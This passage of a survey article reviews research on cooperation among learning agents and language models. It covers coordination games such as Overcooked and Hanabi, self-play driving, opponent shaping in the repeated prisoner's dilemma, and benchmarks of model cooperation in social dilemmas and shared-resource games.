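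Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with a model of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. It moved around them more easily and, like them, used both pots about equally.

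Human data may still be useful. The human model in the comparison came from half of a small set of recordings, with only five games per kitchen, and a better model might have produced a better partner. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

A varied population also doesn't cover everything people do. All 32 agents learned to pursue the same reward, so they varied in how they made soup but not in which soup they tried to make. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes. When a person collected tomatoes, the Fictitious Co-Play agent kept adding onions, and the mixture was worthless. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested a method that deliberately seeks out different conventions. In a trial with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent was the only one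 of four to score significantly higher than an expert human partner.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that people will like a partner. Strouse and colleagues found that people preferred the agent trained with human data to one from an ordinary population, although they delivered similar amounts of soup with each. For Hanabi, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that a team's final score only weakly predicts how much the person likes the program.

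### Recent tests and language models

By 2025, programs could play Hanabi almost perfectly with their own training partners, with a best average of 24.61 out of 25. Playing with people remained an unsolved problem, and researchers could not easily compare their methods because human trials are expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore built artificial partners from more than 147,000 games played by people on the website hanab.live. They trained a network to imitate the players, then improved it through self-play with a penalty for drifting from the human style. Other researchers receive 3,079 of the games to learn from and can test an agent in 1,000 games with the artificial partners, which stay on the organisers' server so that nobody can train with them.

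Dizdarević and colleagues tried several methods in this challenge, including Fictitious Co-Play and an agent built on the language model DeepSeek-R1. They concluded that current methods still have great difficulty working with human-like partners in games with hidden information. Training with a varied population of partners therefore seems to help less in Hanabi than in Overcooked. Strouse and colleagues had warned that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population. The challenge sets a high standard, though. The people on hanab.live follow an elaborate set of shared conventions and average over 23 points in the released games, so a program that fails with them might still play well with casual players.

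In Overcooked, the *CooT* (2025) agent adapts to a partner during the game by using the record of their play so far, without further training.

Language models might have an advantage, since they have read a great deal about how people behave and can reason about a partner. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this in nine small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Both players gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal to Bob for free by switching a light on or off, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that he can see the animal. If the two have agreed that "on" means cat, using the light earns them 10. Strangers have no such agreement, and if Bob reads the light correctly only half the time, they average 0, while removing the wall guarantees them 5.

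Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither meaning was better, then decided that "on" would usually mean cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that "on" naturally meant dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2. Greater general ability therefore did not reliably improve coordination.

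GPT-5.2 did worse when it was told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It now switched on the light regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Hayler and colleagues found the same kinds of failure in a simplified form of Hanabi.

Giving all the models the same short text of general principles for coordination worked better. With this text, pairs of different models consistently removed the wall and earned 5. Other-Play likewise requires separate developers to agree on a training method in advance, but not on what to do in any particular game. Both approaches depend on the developers reaching that agreement, and neither binds a human partner.

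### Driving without human data

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy entirely through self-play and reported better results than specialised systems on three outside benchmarks. This is surprising after Hanabi and Overcooked, since drivers also have to predict what strangers will do.

The Apple researchers built a fast simulator called Gigaflow. It ran 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The roads came from eight artificial maps, which the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored.

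A single network with six million parameters controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Each road user had its own destination, size and handling. The reward covered reaching the destination, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and moving smoothly, but the simulator weighted these aims differently for each road user. Some therefore drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The network received the destination and weights of the road user it was controlling, but not those of the others.

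The three benchmarks were CARLA, which uses hand-designed routes, and nuPlan and Waymax, which use short scenes from recorded traffic. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes and 187 in 44,097 Waymax scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of these collisions and judged that the policy could have avoided only five, all in Waymax. They attributed the rest to faults in the tests, such as scenes that began with two road users already overlapping or simulated cars that swerved into the policy's car. This was the developers' own assessment, but the raw collision rates were also low.

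Their most striking figure is an average of more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For reference, they note that American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. The comparison is weak because every other road user in the test ran the same policy, with its weights set to favour safety. The figure is therefore a self-play score, and the Hanabi agents that averaged 23.97 with their training partners show that such a score may be a poor guide to performance with strangers. The benchmark results are more informative because other software controlled the traffic.

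### Why self-play worked better on the road

One likely reason is the variety in training. A Gigaflow driver met copies of itself that had different destinations and attitudes to risk, so one network in effect supplied a varied population of partners, much like the 96 in Fictitious Co-Play. *SHRED* (2026), a later study of self-play with several kinds of road user, also attributes the diversity in Gigaflow mainly to these settings. But this variety may not remove private conventions, because cautious and reckless drivers that share a network could all learn the same odd habit at junctions, just as the Other-Play agent could use every colour hint to mean the same thing.

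The physical world also limits what an action can mean. A car approaching at speed cannot stop within a metre, whatever its driver intends, whereas a blue hint in Hanabi can stand for anything. Gigaflow drivers could get much of the information they needed by observing the position and speed of nearby road users. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Overcooked players also see everything their partner does, and the self-play agents still bumped into people in the ring-shaped kitchen.

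The kitchen in Overcooked had no rule about which way to go round, but roads have lanes, stop lines and traffic lights, and Gigaflow's reward generally favoured following them. The map therefore fixed many conventions that self-play would otherwise have chosen arbitrarily. The simulator sometimes mirrored the maps, so the policy had to follow the lanes rather than memorise one side of the road. It later coped with both left-hand and right-hand traffic in nuPlan.

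The benchmarks may also have demanded little coordination. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe their policy as driving among recorded human drivers, but no person could respond to it. In nuPlan and Waymax, a formula controlled the other cars, which followed the centre of the lane or a path that a human driver had taken. The scenes lasted 8 to 14 seconds and covered less than 100 m. A policy can do well in such a test by obeying the rules and avoiding moving objects, and it rarely has to work out with another driver who will go first. Hayler and colleagues note that deployed Waymo cars have had trouble working this out.

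There is some evidence that the policy drives like a person. On a Waymo test of how closely simulated road users match recorded ones, it scored 0.62, ahead of several systems trained on human data. But *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, and rewards its drivers during training for acting as a model of human traffic would. Yin (2026), in *Pictura*, cites work in which adding some human data keeps self-play drivers compatible with human conventions. Carroll and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson from Overcooked.

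*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach in other software, with the aim of using it in the Estonian city of Tartu. The resulting models performed worse than Gigaflow's, but the researchers had changed the training in several major ways, so this doesn't refute the earlier finding.

The variety in training and the rules of the road probably both helped, but the benchmarks cannot separate their effects or show how the policy would handle a person who reacts to it. Researchers could find out by having people drive in the same simulated traffic, as Carroll and Strouse had people play Overcooked with their agents, and by including junctions without lights or markings.

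## The repeated prisoner's dilemma: when learners come to reciprocate

Cooks in Overcooked and players of Hanabi want the same result as their partners. In the donation game each player would rather withhold, so predicting the partner correctly isn't enough. Repetition can help, because a player who withholds now may lose a gift later. Whether learning programs discover this depends on how they learn and what they can observe about one another.

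### Why independent learners drift to defection

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of programs on an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player earned −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 0 and the cooperator −3. These are the payoffs of the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, with 2 subtracted from each. The players could base each move on what both had done in the previous round, so tit-for-tat was available. When each player adjusted its policy to raise its own expected total, most pairs ended in mutual defection and averaged about −2 per round.

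Both policies are close to random at the start, so one player's move has little effect on what the other does next. A player that withholds therefore keeps c and loses almost nothing later, and both players learn to give less in every situation. Tit-for-tat would make giving worthwhile for the partner, but a player using it gives up c whenever it returns a gift and benefits only later, when the partner has learned to give more. An independent learner doesn't account for this benefit because it treats the partner as a fixed part of its surroundings.

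### Shaping the partner's learning

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, adds the missing benefit to the calculation. Let θ¹ and θ² be the numbers that define the two policies, and V¹ and V² the players' expected discounted totals. An independent learner changes θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA learner increases V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η∇₂V² is the next step that an independent learner would take in the partner's place. For small steps, this leads to the update

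θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

where δ and η are step sizes. The first correction is the ordinary one. In the second, ∇₂V¹ measures how much player 1 would gain from a change in the partner's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V² measures how player 1's own policy affects the direction in which the partner learns.

A simplified game shows how the second correction can favour reciprocity. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and the partner gives with probability p = 0.5 in every round. Player 1 gives with probability s after a refusal and s + r after a gift, so r measures how strongly it reciprocates. Over a long game, player 1 averages bp − c(s + rp) per round and the partner averages b(s + rp) − cp.

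At r = 0, the ordinary correction for r is −cp = −0.5, because returning more gifts costs money. But player 1 gains 3 for each unit increase in p, and each unit increase in r adds 3 to the partner's benefit from raising p. The second correction is therefore 9η, which outweighs the first if η is above 1/18. Once r passes c/b = 1/3, the partner earns more by giving and starts learning to give.

In the experiments, pairs of LOLA learners usually arrived at tit-for-tat. In a round-robin tournament against other learning methods, LOLA had the highest average return in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player gained by switching from independent learning to LOLA, but a more elaborate version that tried to exploit LOLA gained nothing further. In repeated matching pennies, a zero-sum game, LOLA learners settled on the equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues also got LOLA agents to cooperate in a small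 grid world, where the agents used neural networks and had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour.

LOLA's main weakness is that it assumes its partner is an independent learner, which is false when two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each player expects to shape the other without having to adapt in return. The second correction can also push players away from a stable outcome they have already reached.

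### From LOLA to Advantage Alignment

*LOQA* (2024) summarises several attempts to fix LOLA's problems. Stable Opponent Shaping mixes LOLA with a rule that has stronger convergence guarantees. COLA tries to make the two players' assumptions about each other consistent. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA's tit-for-tat result used policies stored as tables, and replaces LOLA's update with a proximal one, which penalises large changes. LOQA itself models the opponent as a Q-learner.

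*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces opponent shaping to a simpler rule. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than what the policy would earn on average in the same situation. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. For two players, Advantage Alignment replaces player 1's advantage at time t with

A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

where the sum covers all earlier rounds k and β sets the strength of the shaping. If recent rounds have gone well for player 1, the sum is positive and the rule favours actions that help the partner. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the partner.

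Suppose β = 1, γ = 0.9 and there has been one earlier round, in which player 1's advantage was 2. The discounted sum of player 1's past advantages is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If giving now has an advantage of −1 for player 1 and 3 for the partner, the adjusted advantage of giving is −1 + 0.9 × 1.8 × 3 = 3.86, and player 1 learns to give more often. If player 1's earlier advantage had been −2, the adjusted advantage would be −5.86. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learned policy closely resembles tit-for-tat.

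*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes the version for more than two agents, which adds a term for each other agent. This version works with neural networks, continuous choices and incomplete information, so it can handle much more complex games than the prisoner's dilemma.

All these methods still build in an assumption about how the other players learn or choose. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, tried to avoid this. They trained sequence models, which are networks that take in the whole history of an episode, by ordinary reinforcement learning with a varied set of partners. The models learned to respond to each partner based on its behaviour so far, which is in effect a second, faster way of learning that doesn't change the network.

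This helps explain how an ordinary method could produce cooperation. If a partner adapts within the episode, the benefit of influencing it also comes within the episode, so ordinary rewards can include it. Weis and colleagues conclude that combining varied partners with standard training is a scalable way to produce cooperation. Fictitious Co-Play used varied partners in much the same way in the game Overcooked, but there the partners already shared a goal.

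### When ordinary learners keep cooperating

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, a September 2026 preprint, Geng, Chen and colleagues ask when cooperation can last among ordinary learners that don't try to shape each other. They mainly study Q-learners that keep a table of values. Each learner usually picks the action with the highest value, but with probability ε it explores by choosing at random.

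Their test starts by supposing that everyone follows some candidate policy, g. It then works out the value of taking each action once and following g afterwards:

Q(o, a) = R(o, a) + γ Σ T(o, a, o′) Q(o′, g(o′))

Here o is what the learner observes, R is the expected immediate reward, and T is the probability of observing o′ next. The policy passes if, in every situation, the action it prescribes has a higher value than any other.

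Geng and colleagues prove that a policy that passes this test is stable. If the learners' estimates are only slightly wrong, the prescribed actions still look best, so no learner changes its behaviour. Each learner then faces a stationary environment, and its estimates return to the correct values. If another action has a higher value in even one situation, the policy cannot occur in any equilibrium.

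The table applies the test to the repeated donation game when exploration is very rare.

| Policy | Rule | Stable when | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim Trigger | Give only if both gave last time | γ > c/b | γ > 1/3 |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | Give if both made the same choice last time | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | Copy the partner's last move | Never | Never |
| Always give | Give | Never | Never |
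| Always withhold | Withhold | Always | Always |

Against a partner playing Grim Trigger, a player who keeps giving earns b − c in every round, for a discounted total of (b − c)/(1 − γ). A player who withholds earns b once and nothing afterwards. Giving is better if (b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b. After any defection, the partner always withholds, so giving would only waste c.

With Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, the punishment lasts one round. A player who withholds earns b in that round. Both players then withhold and earn nothing, and after that both give again. Over the two rounds that differ, giving earns (b − c) + γ(b − c) and withholding earns b, so giving is better if γ(b − c) > c. The milder punishment requires more patience, and if b is less than 2c, no discount factor is high enough.

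Tit-for-tat fails because its retaliation doesn't benefit the player who carries it out. Suppose both players follow it, and the partner withheld last time while player 1 gave. The partner will now copy player 1 and give. If player 1 retaliates, the two will take turns giving and withholding forever, which is worth (b − γc)/(1 − γ²) to player 1. If player 1 forgives, both will give from now on, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ). With b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, retaliating is worth about 11 and forgiving 20.

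A player patient enough to give after its partner gives is therefore also patient enough to give after its partner withholds, so its best reply to tit-for-tat is to give in every round. If γ is below c/b, the best reply is to withhold in every round. LOLA learners can still learn tit-for-tat because their update also includes how retaliation affects the partner's learning, which ordinary Q-values omit.

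Exploration changes the thresholds. At ε = 0.1, with the same b and c, the formulas give a threshold of about 0.65 for Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. Grim Trigger is stable only if γ is between about 0.39 and 0.97. The upper limit exists because a partner who is supposed to withhold forever will occasionally give by accident. A very patient player would abandon the punishment and keep giving, in the hope of meeting such an accident and restoring cooperation.

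### How learners reach cooperation

The test doesn't show whether learners will reach cooperation, because mutual defection passes it too. In simulations with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.999, Geng and colleagues started Q-learners in mutual defection, and the learners moved to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. They escaped by chance, because each update used a sample of 64 interactions and an unusual sample could make giving look better for long enough to start cooperation. Smaller samples fluctuate more, and in a stag hunt they produced faster escapes. However, these learners discounted future rewards very little, since with γ = 0.999 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 90% of its value.

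In a second set of simulations, the learners chose among 100 ready-made strategies instead of single moves. The population first favoured constant defection, then tit-for-tat, then a generous form of tit-for-tat that sometimes cooperates after a defection. It then cycled among several strategies with cooperation close to 100%. Tit-for-tat may therefore be a useful step towards cooperation even though it fails the stability test.

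Some simulated cooperation is a mistake in learning. In a donation game played only once, withholding is always better, yet two Q-learners can settle into giving most of the time. Each player mostly updates its estimate for the action that currently looks better, so while both mostly give, they rarely revise their estimates for withholding. When withholding starts to look better, both switch to it, its estimate quickly falls, and giving looks better again. Geng and colleagues calculate that this can happen when the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.42 with b = 3 and c = 1, if the players start with optimistic estimates. More exploration removes the effect. A simulation that ends in cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the players have a reason to cooperate, unless someone also checks what each would earn by defecting.

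### Strangers with reputations

Among strangers, reputation can replace a shared history. In Geng and colleagues' model, every player has a label, good or bad. A partner sees this label with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. Under the simplest rule, *image scoring*, giving makes a player's label good and withholding makes it bad. A *discriminator* gives to partners who look good and withholds from the rest.

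If everyone else is a discriminator, an agent that withholds a gift saves c now. At the next meeting, its new partner notices the bad label with probability q and withholds a gift worth b. Giving is therefore better if γqb > c, where γ is the discount factor. With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.5, γ must be above 2/3. With the same b and c, if partners notice fewer than a third of the bad labels, withholding is better however patient the agent is.

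In this result, the learners could choose only how to treat partners who looked good, and the model required them to withhold help from the others. Without this restriction, image scoring would create a problem, because it gives a bad label to a player who punishes a defector. Eight more elaborate rules, known as the *leading eight*, avoid this by treating a good player's refusal to help a bad one as justified. When everybody sees every label, the cooperative policies that go with these rules are all stable for γ above c/b, even without the restriction.

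### Larger groups

Geng and colleagues also study a group game, in which withholding a contribution hurts cooperators along with defectors. Each of k players may contribute c to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r and shared equally, so a contributor gets back rc/k from its own contribution. If k is greater than r, this is less than c, and the game is a social dilemma.

The game has a good state, A, with multiplier r_A, and a bad state, B, with a lower multiplier, r_B. In state A, the chance of falling into B equals the share of players who withhold. The group returns from B to A only if everyone contributes. Simulations of fisheries and other shared resources have similar feedback but many more states and places.

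Suppose everyone contributes in both states. A player who withholds in state A saves c but loses its share of its own payment, so its immediate gain is c(1 − r_A/k). It also creates a 1/k chance of one round in the bad state, which would cost it γ(r_A − r_B)c. Contributing is better if

k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

With r_A = 3, r_B = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the limit on group size is 3 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 4.35. In a group of four, a player who withholds gains 0.25c and later loses about 0.34c on average, so cooperation holds. In a group of five, the player gains 0.4c and loses only 0.27c, so cooperation fails. Greater patience can't sustain cooperation in a group of five, because the limit never exceeds 4.5. In groups of two or three, a contributor in the good state gets back at least what it contributed, so withholding is tempting only in the bad state.

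The formula also requires γ(r_A − r_B) to be at least 1, so that players in the bad state have enough reason to restore the good one. The value here is 1.35.

The limit applies only to groups that contribute in both states. A harsher policy is to contribute in state A and permanently stop contributing in state B. The threat of permanent collapse sustains cooperation in much larger groups, up to 20 players with the same parameter values, and this limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1. But under this policy, one accidental refusal can end cooperation for a very long time. In Geng and colleagues' two-player version, the equivalent policy was fragile in the same way as Grim Trigger.

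Geng and colleagues describe their findings as holding "across scales", meaning across different numbers of players in an interaction. The learners are simple, and most have a small table of values. Every member of a group has the same choices and payoffs. A group of five in this model has no leader, contracts or internal factions, so the limit of 4.35 is weak evidence about five firms or five governments.

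### Who meets whom

Links between players also matter when all the games are played in pairs. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) placed 32 agents on networks where each could meet only its neighbours. The agents used neural networks to estimate Q-values, saw their opponent's last move, and played a prisoner's dilemma with b five times c. The researchers generated 100 networks of each of three types.

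Denser networks led to more mutual defection. When every pair of agents was equally likely to be linked, most runs with a link probability above 20% ended in complete mutual defection. Cooperation survived better where agents had few neighbours and the average path between two agents was long. In one type of network, mutual defection never exceeded 60% of games once the average path was longer than three links. Having few neighbours and having long paths tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate.

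Geng and colleagues also found that learners in their group game reached cooperation sooner on sparser networks. They attribute this to learners on these networks collecting smaller samples between updates, which makes them more likely to escape defection.

In another experiment, Son and colleagues found that letting agents choose their partners encouraged cooperation, but telling them exactly whom they were playing did not. When agents saw only one past move, adding the opponent's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of games, because defectors could pick out agents who always cooperated and avoid those who retaliated. With five or ten past moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50%, and the harm from knowing identities was no longer statistically significant. Recognising a partner can therefore help exploiters as well as reciprocators, especially when they know little else about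 that partner.

### Language models in social dilemmas

Language models are trained on text that describes tit-for-tat, so they don't need to discover it by trial and error. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models cooperate in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player game with a common pot. The six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points.

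In games played once, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Earlier studies had found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than others, and had linked this to the training. Tewolde and colleagues found the same behaviour in newer models that don't reason before answering. They speculate that developers now train these models on reasoning produced by other models. Since defection is the better choice in these games, the models may simply be better at following the instruction.

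The researchers then added arrangements that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player:

- Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, partners changed every round, but players saw one another's records. A fuller version added the records of earlier partners.
- Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone had delegated.
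- Under contracts, players could agree on binding payments that depended on what each did.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and chose among the proposals by vote.

In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives results from a simulation in which users gradually move to the models that earn the most.

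| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Competition among models for users can help or hurt cooperation, depending on the incentives in the game. If the game is played once, without mediation or contracts, competition removes the remaining cooperators. Repetition, mediation or contracts change the incentives, so that competition instead removes models that defect when cooperation would earn more.

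Reputation did worst, though in theory it can support full cooperation as the others can. The models defected in 80–100% of cases against partners who had just defected, which fits a policy of punishment. But they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Fuller records made the results worse, perhaps because the models handled the longer histories badly. This is a harder test than Geng and colleagues' model, where players saw a simple label assigned by a fixed rule.

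Payoffs under contracts were high on average but also unevenly divided. In the equal mix, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. They ran each combination of models only three times, so the averages across many games are more reliable than the results for any one pairing.

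Developers can also change the models instead of the game. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) applies Advantage Alignment to language models to produce strategies that cooperate and are hard to exploit. Tewolde and colleagues object that such methods work only if each model's developers or users choose to adopt them. Repetition, mediation and contracts can work even among models that care only about their own points, but mediation and contracts need somebody to enforce them.

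The games in CoopEval affect only the players. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same arrangements could support collusion when a game also affects outsiders, as when sellers keep prices high by punishing any seller who lowers theirs.

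## Shared resources: learning agents and the commons

In the donation game, a player cooperates or defects in a single move, but whether a boat overfishes a shared fishery depends on where it goes, how much it takes and how long it leaves each area to recover. The crew has to learn how to fish as well as how much. Researchers have studied this problem in small video games, first with pairs of agents and then with groups. Two teams have also trained programs to manage groups in simulation and then tested the programs with people.

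### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, moved the prisoner's dilemma into games of this kind, which they called *sequential social dilemmas*, where cooperation is a property of a whole policy. They chose a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and classed low-scoring policies as cooperative and high-scoring ones as defecting. They then played the two kinds of policy against each other and put the average total rewards in a 2×2 table.

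Two cooperators each get R, and two defectors each get P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T is greater than R), fear (P is greater than S), or both. This is looser than the definition of a social dilemma used so far, because it also includes the stag hunt, where the only reason to defect is fear, and chicken, where the only reason is greed.

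In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each, and a collected apple grows back after a delay. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Agents became more aggressive when apples grew back slowly and when removal lasted longer. Even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all.

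In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. If both are nearby when one of them catches it, each earns more than a lone hunter would, so hunting alone counts as defecting. Wolves hunted together more often when this bonus was larger and when they could share it from further apart. Some wolves found each other before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

A larger neural network had opposite effects in the two games, even though both can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who looked only at the 2×2 tables would expect similar behaviour in each.

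| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger neural network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience to learn from | Less | Less |

Leibo and colleagues explain the first row by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting with a partner takes more skill than hunting alone. On this account, greater ability favours whichever behaviour is harder to carry out, so it can make agents more aggressive or more cooperative. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result and compared only two network sizes, but the explanation is a good reason not to expect more capable agents to be more cooperative in general.

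Whether patience helps cooperation depends on which consequences are delayed. Patience sustained cooperation in the repeated donation game, where the punishment for defecting came later. In Gathering, the benefit of defecting comes later, since an agent must first spend time aiming and firing. Patience can therefore encourage defection there.

### Harvest and Cleanup

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended this work to groups of five with two games that later researchers have often used. In both games, agents earn 1 point for each apple they eat.

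In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5% chance of growing an apple if at least three apples are within two squares, 2% if there are two, 0.5% if there is one and no chance if there are none. A spot in a dense patch therefore refills after about 20 steps on average, and a spot with one apple nearby after about 200. If the agents eat every apple in a patch, it stays bare until the game resets after 1,000 steps. Each agent gains by eating quickly, but the group does better if its members hold back.

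The game Cleanup requires work instead of restraint. Waste builds up in a river and slows the growth of apples in a field some distance away. Each game starts with just enough waste to stop growth. Somebody has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns nothing, while the others stay and eat the apples that result.

Ordinary learners, each maximising its own reward, did badly in both games. The benefit of taking an apple is immediate, but the damage appears much later and depends on what all five agents did, so a learner has great difficulty connecting the damage to its own action. Geng and colleagues' limit on group size came from a model whose players already knew which action was cooperative, whereas these agents also had to discover that.

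### Guilt, envy and fines

Hughes and colleagues' remedy comes from behavioural economics, where *inequity aversion* means a dislike of unequal outcomes. Each of the N agents learns from an adjusted reward:

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

Here rᵢ is the agent's actual reward, and the sums cover the other agents, j. Agents rarely eat at exactly the same moment, so each e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards, with older rewards gradually fading. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others, which the researchers loosely call envy. The β term penalises it for having more, which they call guilt.

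The best results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one of five agents has a recent total of 4 and the others have 2 each. The guilt term reduces the leader's reward by 0.05 × (2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 0.1 points per step. The envy term reduces each other agent's reward by 5 × 2/4 = 2.5 points per step, more than the reward for two apples.

When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group's total reward rose well above that of ordinary learners. Cleaning quickly reduces the guilt penalty because it creates apples for the others. Envy didn't help, since it gives an agent no direct reason to clean.

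In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single agent with the envy term could make the whole group's harvest sustainable by fining others. Every agent in both games can fine another by firing a beam that takes 1 point from itself and 50 from the target, but ordinary learners gain nothing directly from doing so. The envy term gives an agent a motive to fine those that are getting ahead, and in Harvest these are often the ones taking too much.

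Each of these fines destroys 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues found that the fines wiped out a large part of the group's gain from preserving the trees. Threatening a fine destroys fewer points than imposing one, but agents that learn by trial and error have to experience fines before the threat can deter them.

Neither the guilt signal nor the envy signal helped when the researchers delayed it. Both seem to work by turning a distant loss into an immediate one, which the agent can learn from.

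Guilt works only if most of the group has it, because a selfish agent can leave the cleaning to the others and keep eating. Envious agents penalise anyone who does better, including an agent that is simply more skilful.

### Adding altruism to fairness

An agent can satisfy a preference for equality by making everyone equally poor. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, therefore combined fairness with a direct interest in the other agent's reward. For two agents with positive returns, each maximises

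u = [w·R₁^ρ + (1 − w)·R₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R₁ and R₂ are its own and its partner's future returns and w is the weight on its own. If ρ = 1, u is an ordinary weighted average. A lower ρ makes unequal outcomes worth less. With w = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, for example, returns of 4 and 4 are worth 4, while returns of 8 and 0 are worth only 2, although the total is the same.

The researchers tested this in a harder two-agent version of Cleanup, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Both agents cleaned in 9 of 10 training runs, compared with 2 of 10 under inequity aversion. Agents that maximised only the pair's average reward never shared the work. One cleaned while the other ate, and together they earned 42% less than the agents with both preferences. In further tests, more altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, while more concern for fairness divided it more evenly.

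The weight in these runs was w = 0.3, so each agent valued its partner's return more than its own. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tended not to punish free riders, so a selfish newcomer would probably do very well among them. The new agents again did best in the main Harvest comparison, but it used two agents and a single random starting point, so it is much weaker evidence than the ten runs in Cleanup.

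### Payments between agents

Agents can also change one another's rewards directly. In the simplest scheme, gifting, an agent has an extra action that rewards another agent. In other schemes, agents learn how large a reward to offer, or they exchange tokens of a fixed value. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows why fixed values are fragile.

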